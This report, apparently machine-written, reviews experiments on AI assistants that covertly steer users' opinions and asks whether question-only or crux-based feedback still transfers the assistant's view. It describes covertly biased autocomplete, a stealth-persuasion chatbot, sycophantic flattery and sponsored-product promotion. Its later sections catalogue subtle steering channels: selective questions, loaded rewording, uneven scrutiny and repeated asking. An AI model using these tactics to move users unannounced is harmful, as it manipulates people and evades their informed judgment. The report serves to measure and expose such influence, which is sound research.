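# Measuring whether AI feedback without a verdict still moves users toward the model's own view

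## The question and the terms it needs

People ask AI assistants many questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether to leave a job, which policy to support or which line of research deserves more money. An assistant can give an opinion, or it can withhold any opinion and help the user think the question through. Even a reply that gives no opinion may push the user toward a particular conclusion, because the assistant chooses which questions to ask and which assumptions to examine. Measuring that push means finding out how much closer users move to the assistant's own view after feedback that never stated it.

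Take an imaginary research manager who has to divide next year's budget. The manager wants most of it to go to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and little to monitoring, which checks a system's outputs for signs of trouble. Suppose that the assistant, if the manager asked it outright, would usually come down on the side of monitoring. It could reply in three ways:

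- It recommends monitoring, on the ground that interpretability methods have yet to prove themselves on large models.
- It asks which interpretability result has held up on a model as large as the team's own, and how long the team can wait for the next one.
- It points out that the plan depends on methods for small models also working on large ones, and that a team in need of results within a year has set no milestone before then.

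Only the recommendation states a conclusion, but the questions and the list of assumptions are all about the weak points of interpretability, not of monitoring.

Suppose the manager reads the questions, or the list, and switches to monitoring. This does not show that the assistant caused the switch, since an hour of quiet thought might have done the same. We would also need to know what the manager would have decided without the reply, and whether the manager would have chosen interpretability if the assistant had favoured it. Nobody can observe either for a single person, so the evidence has to come from comparing groups. As of December 2026 there appears to be no published trial that compares all three kinds of reply while assigning the assistant's view at random, so much of the method has to come from experiments on related questions.

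### Formats, cruxes and views

Verdict-style feedback states which conclusion the assistant favours and why. Non-verdict feedback helps a user examine a position without saying which conclusion is right. It can be Socratic, consisting of questions for the user to answer, or crux-based, naming the cruxes and internal inconsistencies of the user's position. *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) applied a strict Socratic standard when it evaluated ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as tutors. Its judges graded whether a chatbot asked only questions and whether it used counterexamples, and they counted an immediate solution as a fault. In this report, "format" refers to whether feedback is verdict-style, Socratic or crux-based.

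A crux is a belief that the user could not give up without changing their conclusion. LessWrong's *Double Crux*, an entry on a forum for people interested in rationality, gives the example of someone who thinks a lake is safe to swim in and believes it has no crocodiles. Learning that there was a crocodile would reverse that person's conclusion, so the absence of crocodiles is a crux. Learning that the water is cold might matter to them without changing their conclusion, in which case the temperature is not a crux.

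The idea comes from "double crux", a technique the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed for its workshops on reasoning. Sabien (2017) explained it to the wider rationalist community in *Double crux*. Two people who disagree look for another statement they also disagree about, one that would change either person's mind about the original question. If they disagree about school uniforms, for instance, the statement might be that uniforms soften class distinctions between pupils.

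Crux-based feedback borrows the concept of a crux from the double crux technique but drops the second person. CFAR advises people to look for their own cruxes before hearing their partner's, so as not to anchor on them, and argues that people have a large advantage in knowing the structure of their own beliefs. When an assistant names the cruxes, the user loses that protection against anchoring. An early GPT-based chatbot, described in *Announcing the Double Crux Bot*, stayed closer to the original technique. It helped two people on Slack or Discord lay out their reasoning and left the solution to them. Its makers shut down the hosted version in May 2025. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of the CFAR handbook, calls the technique preliminary and notes that it has "yet to receive formal study".

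"The assistant's view" also needs a definition that does not depend on whether a machine has beliefs. It can be defined as a latent stance, the conclusion a model tends to favour when nobody has told it what to favour. A single answer is poor evidence of that tendency. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed models through five turns of pressure from a simulated user and recorded a verdict at every turn. When questioned directly, the models typically disclaimed any opinion at first and then gave way. Only 31.5 percent of conversations kept the same verdict throughout. In 44 percent of the conversations where the simulated user took a side, the model's verdict did not match that side at the start but did by the end. A researcher who takes the last answer as the model's stance may therefore be recording the user's.

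Experimenters can avoid the difficulty by supplying the view themselves. They choose a conclusion at random and secretly tell the assistant to favour it. This conclusion is called an assigned lean. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) did something similar in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They randomly selected a fifth of the books in an electronic bookshop as sponsored, and the shopping assistant promoted those books without the participants' knowledge.

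Conclusion transfer, the quantity to be measured, is the movement of users' final positions toward the assistant's view caused by its feedback. Researchers can capture both the direction and the cause of this movement by assigning assistants opposite leans and comparing their users' final positions. The difference between the two groups' positions is the lean gap.

### Why withhold a verdict at all

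The usual complaint about AI advice is that it agrees too much. A model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users excessively is called sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than other people did. In their experiments, a single exchange with a sycophantic assistant made participants more certain they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants also trusted such assistants more. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers a mechanism in which an assistant that selects examples to fit what a user already suspects can make the user very certain on very little evidence, even if every example is true.

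An assistant that states its own view avoids flattery but can move users toward that view. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the experimenters presented it as a bank's own and disclosed the bank's interest. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the general risk as AI that steers some users in ways that "distort rather than inform".

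Training a model to agree less does not by itself stop it from influencing users, because a model that moves away from whatever the user suggests is influencing them too. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) put 20 choices between two defensible options to a range of models, once as a neutral question and once as a statement ending in "right?". Early models in each family agreed more often with the tag, and the newest agreed less often. The effect went from +7 points to −32 across generations of Claude, and from +4 to −28 across generations of GPT.

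Non-verdict feedback is meant to avoid both problems. The assistant neither endorses the user's position nor replaces it with another, and the user draws the conclusion. But the format has drawbacks. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether factual claims were true, with optional advice in eight styles. People took about 18 seconds longer per claim with Socratic questions than with direct statements of the key evidence. The direct statements clearly improved accuracy, but the questions did not measurably improve it. The researchers wrote the advice by hand and used each style with its own five claims, so some of the difference may come from the claims. Direct answers also suit factual claims better than disputed judgments.

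A model's influence matters more as more people consult it. Suppose a hundred researchers each ask a different colleague for advice, and each colleague shifts the researcher's view by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, in a random direction. The shifts mostly cancel, and the group's average moves by around 1 point. If all hundred instead ask one model that pushes each of them 3 points the same way, the average moves by 3 points, and it would still move by 3 with ten thousand researchers. A push too small for any one researcher to notice can therefore shift a whole field's priorities. In work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, the advice may concern the oversight of AI itself. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) includes how promising interpretability is among the judgments that an AI could sway.

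Using several vendors' models might restore some variety, though perhaps less than hoped. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, 27 of 44 models from more than a dozen laboratories answered "serendipity" at least once when asked four times to pick a word, and oak made up 94 percent of the trees they named. Naming a favourite tree is very different from setting a research agenda, so this is only a hint that models might share stances on serious questions.

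### The vocabulary of experiments

Random assignment means that chance decides which treatment each participant gets. People who choose to consult an assistant may differ from people who don't, for example in how unsure they are, and random assignment removes such differences between groups on average. A control group doesn't get the treatment, so it shows what would have happened without it. In *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team randomly assigned about 4,000 British and American adults to face decision scenarios with no assistant, with one of two ordinary versions of an assistant, or with a version that encouraged reflection.

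The comparison group limits what a study can establish. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with a non-sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that such a comparison cannot show the effect of consulting an assistant rather than deciding alone. Their own experiment included a no-chat control. About 1,500 Americans each worked through ten of thirty decision tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting a company's earnings. For each task, they said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary assistant, chatted with a more sycophantic one, or had no chat, and then made a final choice.

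Conlon and Schwardmann pooled thirty tasks with answers in dollars, hours and percentages. To put the answers in a common unit, they divided the choices in each task by the standard deviation in that task's control group. The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically fall from their average. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.22 standard deviations is a shift of 4.4 points.

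Any estimate from a sample carries some error. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value 95 percent of the time if the study were repeated many times. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants with the sycophantic assistant rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right", with an interval from 0.81 to 1.26. The whole interval lies above zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation. An interval that includes zero is consistent with no effect, and a wide one is consistent with a large effect that the study was too small to estimate precisely.

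Preregistration means filing hypotheses, rules for excluding participants and planned analyses before seeing the results. For example, Conlon and Schwardmann fixed in advance how many failed attention and comprehension questions would disqualify a participant. This matters for conclusion transfer because there are many reasonable ways to score movement toward a view, and a researcher who chose one afterwards could probably find one that shows an effect.

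### Changing, improving and converging

Readers can easily mistake three other results for conclusion transfer. One is that users change their minds at all. In the fact-checking study by Sabouri and colleagues, people revised their first answer about 63 percent of the time after Socratic questions, but revisions toward the truth barely outnumbered those away from it. A count of changed minds would make such feedback look influential, even though it moved people in no particular direction.

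Transfer is also distinct from greater accuracy. When a question has a right answer and the assistant favours it, transfer and improvement look identical, and they can be told apart only when the assistant is wrong. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot's influence improved or damaged decisions depending on which fund it promoted. Good advice can therefore involve a great deal of transfer, and a finding of transfer does not by itself show harm. Disputed judgments usually have no established right answer to check against, which is one reason to measure influence separately from accuracy.

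Users may also become more alike. Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatting with the ordinary assistant brought people who initially leaned opposite ways 0.22 standard deviations closer together, even though it mostly raised points in favour of each person's initial leaning. On tasks with right answers, errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. But their measure of convergence compares the two groups of users with each other, not with the model's own view.

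Users can move closer to each other without moving closer, on average, to the assistant's view, and the reverse can also happen. In an invented example, two users start at 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale, and the assistant's view is at 80. If they finish at 40 and 60, the gap between them halves, but their average distance from the assistant's view stays at 30 points. If they finish at 40 and 80, they are still 40 points apart, but both have moved 10 points toward the assistant's view.

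## Experiments with assistants that push a view unannounced

Research on unannounced influence grew out of work on autocomplete, which suggests the next words as someone types. Autocomplete never states an opinion, but its suggestions can repeatedly favor one side of an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a tool changes what people write and what they think afterwards. They called the effect "latent persuasion".

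### The 2023 writing experiment

In the experiment, 1,506 American adults had to reply to a post in a mock Reddit discussion, writing at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They were randomly assigned to a control group of 507 who wrote alone, a group of 508 whose assistant favoured social media, or a group of 491 whose assistant opposed it.

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 produced the suggestions. When a participant stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the software sent the draft to the model, and a suggestion appeared in grey text, letter by letter. Participants could accept it word by word with the tab key, request a different one or carry on typing. The software put a hidden instruction before the draft, asking for an explanation of why social media is good (or bad) for society. In early tests this was too weak, because the model's suggestions supported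 the other side when participants argued firmly for it. The team therefore added another hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Human raters judged that 86 percent of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62 percent when it finished a sentence the participant had begun.

The team measured writing and attitudes separately. For the writing, 500 judges labelled participants' sentences as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. For attitudes, participants completed a survey after the task that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The team did not put that question first, so that participants would be less inclined to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

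In the control group, 28 percent of sentences argued that social media is good and 38 percent that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that it is good (95 percent confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30). People with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad (1.79 to 2.24). On a scale from −1 for bad to 1 for good, each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

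Haste accounts for some of the shift. Participants earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and accepting suggestions is a quick way to finish. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But most participants did much of the writing themselves. On average, they wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and took only 11.5 percent whole from the model.

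The survey showed a smaller effect than the posts did. In the control group, 35 percent said social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant. On a numerical scale, the favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction, a gap of roughly 0.41 between the two groups. Each shift in attitude was less than half the corresponding effect on writing. Some of the opinion in the posts was the model's own wording, so scoring only the posts would overestimate how far people's views had moved.

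Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of those whose assistant agreed with them thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those whose assistant disagreed with them. More than half of those whose assistant disagreed with them still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. About 34 percent of participants whose assistant agreed with them said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20 percent of the others. Asking users whether an assistant influenced them is therefore a poor substitute for comparing groups.

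These splits by agreement rest on a weak measurement. The team asked participants only at the end what they had believed before the task, because stating a view beforehand might have made them feel committed to it. The assistant shifted even those recollections, by 14 percent of a standard deviation. The main comparison between randomly assigned groups doesn't need a baseline, but without one measured before the task, we can't reliably say who moved, or whether opponents of the assistant's view moved less than its supporters.

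Jakesch and colleagues also used one topic, chosen because people had mixed views on it and were willing to deliberate. They deliberately made the model lean strongly to find out what such a tool could do, and expected most deployed models to lean less. But each participant used the assistant only once, whereas people use real assistants repeatedly. The experiment showed that an unannounced lean can shift attitudes, but did not show how large the shift would be in everyday use.

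### More topics, a baseline and warnings

Several of the same researchers addressed some of these gaps in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost.

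In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, while others received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. Another group instead read a list of the model's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people with autocomplete finished nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote alone. Autocomplete also moved attitudes more than the list did.

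The list helps separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of writing with them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the biased viewpoints into their own text. The comparison supports that conclusion but doesn't rule out other explanations. People saw the whole list before writing, whereas the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote and fit the sentence in progress. Autocomplete might therefore have had more influence because its arguments came at the right moment or came repeatedly, rather than because people wrote them down.

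About 30 percent of the participants with autocomplete accepted none of its words, yet Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. People who refuse every suggestion are not a random subset, so comparing them with the control group may give a biased estimate. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, those who refused would have started further from the assistant's view than the average participant, and the comparison would tend to understate any shift toward it. Seeing the suggestions may have been enough to change what these people thought about, or what they wrote in their own words.

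In the other experiment, the researchers supplied the missing baseline by recording the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, which gave participants time to forget their exact answers. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. Attitudes moved from the baseline toward the assistant's side, but not in the control group.

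This design is broader than the 2023 experiment but lacks one of its strengths. Each topic had an assistant with only one lean, so there is no lean gap to calculate between groups that wrote about the same topic with opposite assistants. A comparison with people who wrote alone measures the effect of the lean together with any effect of having an assistant at all. For instance, if writing about the death penalty with any assistant made people more liberal, that shift would be included in the apparent effect of a liberal lean.

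To protect participants, the researchers also warned some of them about the bias before the task and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither message measurably reduced the shift. Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, a blog post that quotes the paper, adds that the messages were inspired by ones in real AI applications. Disclosing the bank's interest made no difference in Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment either. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need a warning alongside each biased suggestion. The experiments did not test such warnings, and they measured only short-term effects.

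### Eight weeks of covert argument

These participants all wrote about a topic the researchers had set. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) examined what happens when people choose their own topics. They ran a preregistered field experiment, which took place in ordinary life, and randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy. The second used the same kind of chatbot without this modification. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

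The covert chatbot argued against a participant's view only when the policy came up naturally, so someone who spent the eight weeks asking for recipes and help with emails would have seen no arguments. The treatment was therefore possible exposure to covert arguments, and the amount each participant saw depended on what they talked about.

Eight weeks with this chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a policy question with two possible answers. The covert chatbot's effect is about a sixth of the effect of each assistant in the 2023 writing experiment, although participants used the chatbot for eight weeks and the writing assistant for only a few minutes.

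The covert effect may also be indistinguishable from zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of about ±0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow the margin. Even at the upper end of that rough range, the covert effect would be about 0.12, a third of the effect of the open conversation.

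An average like this also doesn't show how the effect is spread across users. It includes everyone who had the covert chatbot, whether or not they mentioned the policy. If people who never mentioned it did not move, the average effect is the share who mentioned it multiplied by the average shift among them. If covert argument moved those people as much as the open conversation moved its participants (0.36), only about 9 percent of users would have needed to mention the policy to produce an average of 0.034. If half of users mentioned it, the average shift among those who did would have been about 0.07.

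A survey of the whole group would look the same whether covert argument is powerful but rarely has an opportunity to work, or has many opportunities but little effect. The difference matters to someone seeking advice. A research manager who asks an assistant how to divide a budget has already given it an opportunity to argue covertly, so only the second possibility would be reassuring.

The chatbot argued against whatever each participant already thought, so it pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other. The experiment therefore measures the effect of covertly contradicting people's views, but not of quietly reinforcing them. These shifts also would not add up to a change in public opinion in one direction, as they would if a single model leaned the same way with everyone.

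### What could reconcile the results

Exposure is the most obvious difference. Everyone in the writing experiments had to spend several minutes on the topic, and the software offered a suggestion at almost every pause. The bookshop experiments by Salvi and colleagues fit this explanation. Every participant had come to choose a book, so nobody could avoid the subject of the promotion. Participants chose sponsored books nearly three times as often when the assistant tried to persuade them as when they used a traditional search engine. Covert influence can evidently be large when it concerns the task people are already doing.

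The amount of argument within a conversation may matter too. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, and the researchers traced the advantage to how quickly the systems presented large amounts of information. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and length.

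But more text does not always persuade more. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of an AI that argued against conspiracy beliefs. Telling the AI to be brief cut its output from about 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and the number of claims by about a third, without detectably weakening its effect on beliefs. Telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument weakened that effect sharply. A passing remark about an economic policy might therefore contain too little evidence to change views much, even if a short but substantive exchange would. Velez and colleagues' comparison can't settle this, because participants decided how much to discuss the policy. An experiment could settle it by requiring everyone with a covert chatbot to discuss the policy once.

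Secrecy is a less convincing explanation. The open conversation was also focused on the policy and certain to take place, unlike the covert treatment, so the tenfold difference between 0.36 and 0.034 does not isolate the effect of honesty about the aim. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that presented relevant facts and counterarguments without being instructed to persuade reduced belief in conspiracies by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. Warnings also made little difference in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment. These results suggest that what an assistant says about an issue matters more than whether the user knows its purpose, although neither experiment compared open and covert versions of the same chat.

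The choice of topic cannot explain the gap inside the eight-week experiment, because one open conversation moved views on the policy by 0.36 standard deviations, which shows that people could be persuaded on it. Topic is harder to rule out as an explanation for differences across experiments. People's views on social media may be easy to shift, but the writing assistants also moved views on the death penalty and fracking. Topic may instead have mattered by limiting exposure, if people seldom talk to a chatbot about economic policy.

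Delay could account for part of the difference. The writing experiments measured attitudes soon after the task, while the effect of a covert argument in the first week of the field experiment had almost two months to fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained one month after conversations with GPT-4o about British political issues. If an effect of 0.36 standard deviations faded by the same proportion, 0.13 to 0.15 would remain, still about four times the covert result. Fading and limited exposure together could account for all of the difference. If a quarter of users had raised the policy and 40 percent of the original effect had survived, the average would be 0.036. This arithmetic shows only that the explanation is possible. Testing it would require measuring attitudes shortly after each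 covert argument and again at the end of the experiment.

The act of writing cannot by itself explain why people moved toward the assistant's view, because the control groups in the autocomplete experiments wrote essays too. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) used a similar control in a study of spoken conversations about feminism, having control participants record their own views without a model. Writing may still contribute through self-persuasion, if a slanted assistant changes what people write and they then adopt the view they have expressed. The list of arguments in the standardized testing experiment is the closest existing test of this. Writing is not necessary for a large effect, since the open conversation in the field experiment had a larger effect than the 2023 autocomplete tool. Writing could still help explain why unannounced suggestions worked in an essay and barely worked in everyday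 chat.

### Whether laboratory effects carry over

Velez and colleagues conclude from their result that survey experiments that assign participants to openly persuasive conversations with chatbots probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into such conversations. In an earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) similarly divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Laboratory experiments mostly measure acceptance because they guarantee receipt. According to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the difficulty of getting many people to engage with political chatbots substantially limits their influence for now.

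In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if laboratory results carried over to the real world, the influence of persuasive models should be visible by now, since campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to them. Tadepalli finds no evidence of it. This is a reasonable challenge to predictions of mass persuasion, but it applies less well to an assistant with a lean that nobody planned. There would be no campaign for an observer to notice, and the effect would be spread across many separate decisions, each with its own plausible reasons.

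Laboratory experiments have also found effects on behaviour, not just on survey answers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. However, the researchers arranged these conversations, so the result doesn't show how often people would have them by choice.

The strength of the lean also limits how far the results carry over. The writing experiments used models explicitly instructed to take a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models given such instructions with the same models without them. The instructed models persuaded people, while the uninstructed ones had no detectable effect, and their confidence interval excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. An experiment with a strong assigned lean can therefore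 show that a format can transmit a view, but not that a model's ordinary leanings are strong enough to do the same.

Both sides of the dispute are partly right about feedback on a user's own reasoning. The field experiment is good evidence against assuming that the effect of a covert lean will build up over weeks of unrelated conversations. It is weaker evidence about requests for advice, because a user who asks for advice has already raised the topic and is paying attention to it. Such requests expose users to the lean much as a laboratory experiment does, but they resemble everyday life in almost every other way, including the user's stake in the outcome and the chance to consult other people before deciding.

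### Claims in place of questions

In all three lines of research, the assistant supplied claims. The autocomplete tools proposed sentences that argued for a side, and the covert chatbot argued against the user's view. Participants could adopt these claims by pressing a key or by believing them. Socratic feedback on the manager's budget would offer no sentence to accept. Crux-based feedback would make claims about the manager's plan, such as which assumptions it depends on, but would not argue that monitoring deserves the money.

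Removing the argument could weaken the assistant's influence, or most of the influence could remain if the choice of what to examine matters more than the wording. The existing comparisons don't distinguish these outcomes. Autocomplete and the static list both deliver arguments for the same side, and the covert and open chatbots differ mainly in how much they argue. No experiment kept the assistant's lean fixed while replacing its claims with questions or cruxes.

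## How questions and cruxes can carry a view

An assistant that states no conclusion still chooses what to examine, how to word its feedback and when to stop, and each choice can favour one side. Suppose again that the research manager favours interpretability and the assistant leans toward monitoring, but the assistant gives only questions and cruxes. Its lean could reach the manager through at least seven channels, and a single reply may use several of them.

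### Choosing what to raise

The assistant might ask "How long can the team wait for an interpretability result it can use?" without also asking "Which failures would monitoring miss?", even though both questions are fair.

A small model with invented numbers shows how selection alone could shift a judgment. Ten considerations of equal weight bear on whether to choose option A, five for it and five against. The model measures belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A probability of 50 percent is a log-odds of 0, and each consideration adds or subtracts 0.3. A user who has thought of none of them starts at 50 percent. The feedback then raises three considerations for A and one against:

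log-odds = (3 × 0.3) − (1 × 0.3) = 0.6

probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)) ≈ 0.65

The user moves from 50 to about 65 percent without hearing a verdict. If an assistant with the opposite lean raised one consideration for A and three against, the same user would end up at about 35 percent. The lean gap would be nearly 30 points.

Feedback that raised two considerations on each side would not shift the user's view. A user who had already weighed all ten considerations should not move either, because the feedback contains nothing new to them. The lopsided feedback leaves out six considerations, two for A and four against, and a user who later thought of those six would return to 50 percent.

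What a user already knows can reverse the effect. Someone who has weighed only the three points in favour of A starts at 71 percent. The same feedback lowers this user to 65 percent, because the only point new to them counts against A.

Under the model's assumptions, people change their views when they encounter considerations new to them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, AI systems argued for assigned positions. Systems instructed to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for those instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. But these systems argued openly for a side, so the results do not show that a question raising the same consideration would be as persuasive.

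### Questions that contain their answer

A question can assume the point in dispute. A manager who is asked "What will the team do when its interpretability methods fail to scale?" has to either plan for the failure or interrupt the conversation to challenge the premise. A questioner can also phrase a proposal as a question and wait for a yes.

In Plato's *Meno*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno* dates to about 385 BCE, Socrates claims that he is only asking questions. In the translation on Perseids, an online platform for ancient texts, he asks an enslaved boy how to draw a square with twice the area of one with two-foot sides. The boy suggests doubling the side, but that gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. He then tries three feet, which gives nine, and finally admits that he does not know.

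Up to that point, Socrates has mostly drawn out the consequences of the boy's own answers. Then he introduces the solution himself by pointing to a line from corner to corner and asking whether it cuts each square in two. The boy says yes, and for the rest of the proof he mainly agrees, counts and points. Socrates still credits the boy with the conclusion, and Meno accepts that every opinion was the boy's own.

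It is hard to deny that these questions are leading, since Socrates was the one who suggested the diagonal. In his defence, the boy could check each step by counting squares. A manager has no comparable way to check a suggestion about research priorities.

People can also follow such questions to the end without understanding the answer. In *From ancient Greece to modern education*, Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011) took participants through a modern version of the dialogue, and almost half could not then double a square of a different size. In *Producing or reproducing reasoning?*, Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman (2017) tested a classroom version with teenagers. Afterwards, 57 percent of those who took the lesson could solve the problem, compared with none of the control group. Those who succeeded also did better on other problems involving the diagonal. Leading questions can therefore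 teach some people and only get agreement from others, and the final answer alone may not show which has happened.

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates uses questions to lead a boy to the right answer to a geometry problem. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) instead tested questions with false premises in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a video of an armed robbery and gave most of them 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One mentioned the place "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

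People in the control group, who answered no such questions, later misremembered 10.8 percent of the five details. The figure was 21.6 percent for people who answered the questions on a form and 26.8 percent for people who answered a scripted chatbot, and the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. It was 36.4 percent for people who answered a generative chatbot, but the researchers had also instructed that chatbot to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them, so only the form and the scripted chatbot show the effect of the questions alone. A week later, the gap between the scripted chatbot group and the control group had fallen from 16 points to 8 because the control group's memories had become less accurate.

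### Restating the user's claim

A manager says, "I want to put most of the money into understanding our models." The assistant replies, "So you would bet most of the budget on one unproven method?" The question describes the same plan, but a manager who answers yes has accepted the words "bet" and "unproven". In *The AI's Poker Face*, a second model that coded the transcripts found this kind of reframing in 98 percent of the conversations.

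Changing one word in a question can change the answer. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going, varying only the verb. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour when the verb was "smashed" and 31.8 when it was "contacted".

The verb might only have tipped people who were wavering between two speeds. To test whether it also changed what they remembered, Loftus and Palmer showed another 150 students a film of an accident and asked them a week later whether they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen of the 50 students whose speed question had used "smashed" reported seeing glass, compared with seven of the 50 whose question had used "hit" and six of the 50 who had not been asked about speed. Loftus and Palmer suggested that the questioner had labelled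 the accident a smash by using the word, and that the label had become part of the students' memory.

People remember a four-second accident poorly and judge speed badly, but the manager knows the plan well and may reject the word "bet". Wording should have more effect on users who have not yet decided how to describe their own position.

### Examining one side and asking again

In crux-based feedback, the assistant looks for inconsistencies, and most positions contain some. It might reply, "You reject monitoring as unproven, but you accept interpretability based on results from small models." The point is sound, but if the assistant checks only arguments against monitoring for inconsistencies, only managers who favour interpretability will face objections.

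Uneven scrutiny differs from selecting considerations in advance because it depends on what the user says. *The AI's Poker Face* gives an example. When GPT-4o had to maintain that feminism has gone too far, it engaged with the stated reasons of 92 percent of users who agreed but only 24.5 percent of those who disagreed. The model usually avoided its opponents' reasons instead of challenging them, so the result shows that scrutiny can be uneven but doesn't show that uneven scrutiny persuades people.

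An assistant can also repeat a question until the user gives way. It might ask, "Are you still comfortable with that split?" after every defence of interpretability, and move on as soon as the manager mentions monitoring. Suppose half the managers start on each side, and each time they are asked this question they have a 10 percent chance of switching. If the assistant asks up to five times, but only asks those who favour interpretability, 41 percent of them will switch, and support for monitoring will rise from 50 to about 70 percent. If it asked both sides equally often, the switches would cancel on average. The effect comes from the rule for when to stop asking, so the questions need not contain any argument.

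### Guessing what the assistant thinks

Users may also work out the assistant's view from its behaviour and defer to it. If the manager proposes a budget and the assistant only asks, "Is that your final allocation?", the manager may take the question as a polite sign of disapproval.

In *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020) studied this inference in preschool children. Each child guessed which of two cups hid a sticker, and the experimenter then asked whether that was the child's final guess. Fourteen of 22 children switched when the experimenter had looked under the cups, compared with seven of 22 when the experimenter had not. In a repeat, the numbers were 12 of 18 and six of 18.

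The children may have been reasoning sensibly. Adults readily confirm a right answer but often hesitate to call an answer wrong, so a neutral question hints that the answer was wrong. In recorded conversations between mothers and young children, Bonawitz and colleagues found that mothers responded with a neutral question to 8 percent of correct answers and 35 percent of incorrect ones. These figures come from only 84 answers, but they imply that a child who thought the first guess was equally likely to be right or wrong should, after a neutral question, think it about 80 percent likely to be wrong.

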